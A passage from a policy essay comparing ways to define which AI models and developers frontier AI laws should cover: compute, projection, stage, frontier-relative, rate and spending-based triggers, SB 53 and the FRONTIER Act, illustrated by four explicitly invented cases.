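If the threshold moves with the most advanced models, a developer that falls further behind each year isn't certain to cross it, however long the horizon. Of the four repairs, this one best keeps the rule selective, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about where AI development will end. Its drawback is that the category is less closely tied to danger, since an unchanged model can leave it when a competitor improves.

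Forecasting also becomes harder, because the developer has to predict its competitors' progress as well as its own. Suppose it expects its model to score 60 and the line to be at 70 on the release date, each with a standard error of 8. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is 8 × √2, or about 11.3, and the chance of crossing is about 19%. If the line were fixed at 70, the chance would be 11%. The developer can do little to improve its forecast of the line because competitors keep their plans secret.

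Letting models leave regulation gradually would reduce the harm from a threshold that moves too fast. In the EU, if the European Commission designates a model based on its capabilities or impact, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new and detailed reasons.

### Duties that recur without a destination

Lawmakers could also require developers to keep checking a model's current capabilities, instead of basing rules on its predicted capabilities. The European Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to combine continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to review their safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year.

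*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) gives a more general argument for this approach. An audit before release captures one moment, and release changes the conditions under which the auditor tested the model, so every evaluation seems to be out of date as soon as it is useful. The paper proposes continued monitoring and giving institutions the power to revise their objectives. Much of the technology exists. *Beyond Training* found commercial versions of the underlying technology for 15 of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, though it rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models.

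When training never stops, the law still has to specify which changes require a new check. *SoftModel* (2026), a design for a model that learns while in service, offers one possible point for that check. The model learns in a working copy, and users receive only versions that have passed through a gate. A regulator could require a test at the gate without deciding when training ended. The test would not address theft or internal use of the working copy, which may be more capable than the version users see.

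The FRONTIER Act would require a disclosure after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the parameters. Routine retraining might not count, and even if it did, small updates could avoid the rule. If each update adds a tenth of a point to a test score and the developer releases four a day, the model gains 12 points in a month, though no single update is significant. The officials who write the detailed criteria could prevent this by measuring change from the last full assessment instead of from the previous version.

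Recurring duties work without an endpoint, but they don't determine who should be subject to them. The FRONTIER Act still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide that, with a review of the figure every two years. Recurring duties also provide little of the early warning that makes a trajectory trigger attractive.

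## Regulating the developer instead of the run, and four test cases

If lawmakers attach duties to the company that trains a model, they don't have to decide when a training run comes under the law. Once a company qualifies, its duties apply throughout development, from the first trial runs to updates after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for this approach. They contrast it with model-based rules, such as compute thresholds, and with use-based rules, which regulate what people do with AI.

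### The case for company-level duties

Under sample wording offered by Ball and Ramakrishnan, a company would qualify if it spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a law could count spending on compute alone. Because planned spending counts, this is partly a projection trigger, but the company only has to forecast its own budget, which it does anyway, and no more than a year ahead.

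They also argue that compute is getting harder to count. Runs often fail partway and engineers restart them from an earlier snapshot, so a law must specify whether the lost work counts. A developer might also use a regulated model to invent a more efficient design, then train a new model of that design with too little compute to reach the threshold. Legislators could write rules for both cases, but states might write different ones, so a model could be regulated in one state but not in another.

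They also argue that many risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and the other is a weak model that has that knowledge. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend auditing whole companies, because an auditor who examines only one component may misjudge the overall risk.

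Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American regulators approve drugs individually, which works because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug that has already shipped more dangerous. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. An AI model is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on continuing work by the company that runs it.

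A company-level rule also doesn't need a legal definition of a new model. Developers would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models they train, store or use. Between reports, they would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whether they call the result a new model or an update. This works well for models that change every day. But developers would still judge what counts as "major" or "substantial", as Anthropic does when it decides whether a model is significantly more capable than the last.

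### How far American law has moved

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrids, in which a compute threshold brings a company under the law and the duties then cover its wider activities. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step. American lawmakers have mostly chosen hybrids, though in theirs the heaviness of the duties depends on the company's size.

California's SB 53 classifies a frontier developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to the bill's text at Counsel Stack. Utah's failed bill used the same amount, as Broadband Breakfast reported. So did the June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July the draft's sponsors replaced the single revenue test with tiers that combine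 revenue with spending on AI development. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Size over the past 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No size test, only the compute threshold | Transparency reports on new frontier models, and incident reports |
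| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | A published safety framework, a yearly outside audit and registration |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

These tiers may change. The revision Trahan outlined in November would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

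The period over which a law measures a company's size affects how soon its duties begin. A new company that spends $100 million a month on AI from January would qualify under Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording as soon as it had a budget of $1.2 billion for the year. Under the FRONTIER Act, which checks the past 36 months on the first day of each month, it would meet the spending test on 1 November. California's test uses only the previous year's revenue, so the company would not count as large until the January after its first year with revenue above $500 million.

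One proposal drops the compute threshold. Representative Pramila Jayapal (D-Washington) released a framework in October 2026 under which every AI company would need a federal charter, and those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company". A rule about companies therefore also has unclear boundaries, because nearly every large business now uses AI and many adapt models for their own purposes.

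### Objections and replies

*The California Report* calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable". Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which showed that a fairly small firm can build a very influential model. Under a head-count threshold, even Anthropic and OpenAI could count as small, while a huge company in another industry could qualify because it was trying out AI.

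A test based on AI spending avoids the second problem, since a supermarket chain's grocery sales don't count towards it, but it doesn't address the first. *The California Report* also accepts revenue or head count as a measure when the aim is to protect startups, which is roughly how SB 53 uses revenue. The objection is stronger against a law that uses company size alone to decide who poses a serious risk.

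Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they think entity-based regulation might not be enough, though it would still be necessary because the leading companies would pose risks of their own. They admit they have no very good answer for the remaining models. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, partly with the help of the best models.

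Spending is also an imperfect measure of risk. The FRONTIER Act counts money for "security, or evaluation" as AI development spending. If two developers each spend $980 million on training over three years, and one spends another $30 million on security and testing, only the more careful one reaches the $1 billion threshold. Congress could exclude safety spending, but companies would then have a reason to relabel other costs as safety.

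Revenue is a worse measure for a company that has no product yet. A laboratory could spend $3 billion on research, use its models only internally and earn almost nothing. It would not be a large developer in California, or under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both high spending and high revenue. Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation requires only one of the two, so it would cover such a company if it also passed the compute threshold. That design is better because a regulator would especially want to know about a powerful model that nobody outside the company has seen.

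Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need less frequent revision than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. That is probably right for the leaders, but a spending threshold also becomes outdated. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $110 million in two years.

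A company might also split its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking. With only five to ten American firms at the frontier, an attempt to split one up would be obvious. Careless drafting could still create a gap. SB 53 counts companies under direct or indirect control, but the U.S. House text defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes subsidiaries the developer owns directly, which the sponsors almost certainly didn't intend.

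### Four invented cases

The four cases below are invented, and so are their figures. They show how each kind of rule would treat the same development work.

- **Case A.** A large company plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day for 100 days. It spent $6 billion on AI last year, has revenue of $20 billion and has already trained one model above 10²⁶ FLOP.
- **Case B.** A startup that spends $40 million a year uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil a leading model, whose parameters another company has published. The new model scores as well as the best models of five months earlier.
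- **Case C.** A mid-sized company pre-trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It then adds 5 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning a day and will stop only when the gains run out. It spent $700 million on AI last year and has budgeted $1.1 billion for this year. Its revenue over the past three years was $90 million, and it has never trained a larger model.
- **Case D.** The company in case A also sells a smaller model, which it released after using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It keeps training this model on users' feedback, at 5 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. At release the model was eight months behind the best, and it improves half as fast as they do.

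The fixed compute and projection rules use the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and count all of a model's training except its teacher's. The projection rule uses a 12-month projection. The stage rule applies to any general-purpose model above 10²³ FLOP. The rate rule is triggered only if the whole field moves at twice its baseline pace, and the assumed pace is 1.5 times baseline. The developer rule is Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. The last row assumes that the July version of the FRONTIER Act has been in force for more than a year, and that "initiated the training" has its narrow meaning.

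| Rule | A: large planned run | B: distilled model | C: open-ended training | D: released model that keeps training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute: more than 10²⁵ FLOP used | From day 5 | Never | From a third of the way through pre-training | From 200 days after release |
| Projection: expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within 12 months | Before the run | Never | Before pre-training | Once the company plans the daily updates |
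| Stage: tests before first release, at 10²⁵ FLOP and at each doubling after that | Days 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, and before release | Once, before release | Twice in pre-training, then on days 20, 100 and 260 of reinforcement learning, and before release | Before release, 200 days after it, then six years after it |
| Frontier-relative: scores no more than a year behind the best | Once a snapshot scores high enough | Once someone tests the model | Once a snapshot scores high enough | Until eight months after release |
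| Rate: the field moves at twice its baseline pace | No | No | No | No |
| Developer: more than $1 billion a year on AI, spent or planned | Already applies | Never | From the start of the budget year | Already applies |
| Compute and size: the FRONTIER Act's large tier | Already applies | Never | From day 140 of reinforcement learning | To the company, but not to this model |

With the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the fixed compute rule would apply from day 50 in case A and from day 140 of the reinforcement learning in case C. It would never apply in case B, and would take about 50 years to apply in case D.

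The rate rule depends on the pace of the whole field, so it can't help to choose among the four models.

#### The distilled model

Case B is the hardest. Only two of the seven rules cover it, even though the startup's model is close to the best in the world.

A developer rule handles distillation inside a large company well but fails when an outsider does the distilling. If the company in case A had distilled the same model from one of its own, the rule would have applied from the start, without needing to count the teacher's compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a real example of such a model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding but probably used less compute than the usual American threshold.

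Lowering the spending threshold wouldn't solve this. At 40% utilisation, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 4.2 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $8.4 million, roughly 1/120 of the $1 billion threshold. A threshold low enough to cover the startup would also cover many companies whose models are far from the frontier.

The frontier-relative rule works because it measures how well the model performs instead of how much compute was used to train it. A version based on compute would miss the startup, since a tenth of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run is still more than eight times what the startup used. But measuring performance requires somebody to test the model, and the startup has little reason to volunteer a high score. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that triggers based on dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking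 for those abilities.

The stage rule avoids this problem by requiring everyone who develops a general-purpose model above 10²³ FLOP to test it before release. Supporters of compute thresholds want to spare small companies this expense, but a short automated test would cost much less than a full evaluation and would probably be enough to identify a model as strong as this one. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compatible approach, letting a system qualify for audits in more than one way, for example through general performance or a specific dangerous ability. A spending test for large companies and a score test for everyone else would cover all four cases.

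#### The run with no set end

The model in case C clearly exceeds the European threshold, because pre-training alone takes it past 10²⁵ FLOP. The American threshold is harder to apply, because the model reaches it only if the reinforcement learning lasts 140 days.

The test in SB 53 is whether the company "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations. This company intends to continue for as long as the model improves, so it has no intended total. Whether a forecast exceeds the threshold depends on its time horizon. On the first day of reinforcement learning, a forecast for the next 90 days gives 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and a forecast for the next 12 months gives 2.1 × 10²⁶, which is well above it.

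The developer rule avoids the problem because a budget covers a fixed year. Although the company doesn't know when its training will end, it plans to spend $1.1 billion by December. The rule is still sensitive to small differences, since it would not have covered the company if the budget had been $950 million.

The hybrid laws work less well. The company meets the FRONTIER Act's size test from the beginning, but on the narrow reading it isn't a frontier developer until day 140. It then has until day 230 to publish its safety framework, and by then the model will have used 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP. California's law would never require the company to publish a framework at its present revenue, however long the training lasted.

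#### The large company's two models

In case A, every rule except the rate rule eventually applies, and the developer rule applies first. But it applies so early that it gives the regulator no sign that a large run is coming, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report an upcoming run. The projection rule provides that warning.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal could provide it too, since starting a run this large is surely a major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. The company would then have to forecast the effect of its own run, as it would under a projection trigger. Regulating the company removes the question of whether the law applies, but a regulator that wants notice of particular runs still has to specify which ones.

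Case D shows that the scope of a duty matters as much as its trigger. The company is in the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, but the safety framework it must publish only needs to cover its "frontier" models, meaning those above 10²⁶ operations. The framework can omit the smaller model, even though that model changes every day and was only eight months behind the best at release. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's version, the company's regular reports would include it. Congress could get the same result by extending the framework to every general-purpose model that a large developer trains or uses, with lighter treatment for weak ones.

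The other rules cover case D for only part of the time or at badly spaced intervals. The frontier-relative rule stops applying about six weeks after the fixed compute rule starts, because the model falls further behind its competitors even as it accumulates compute. The stage rule requires a test after 200 days and then none for more than five years, because the model trains so slowly that its compute takes that long to double. Testing every six months would suit this model much better, but it could miss the whole 100-day run in case A.
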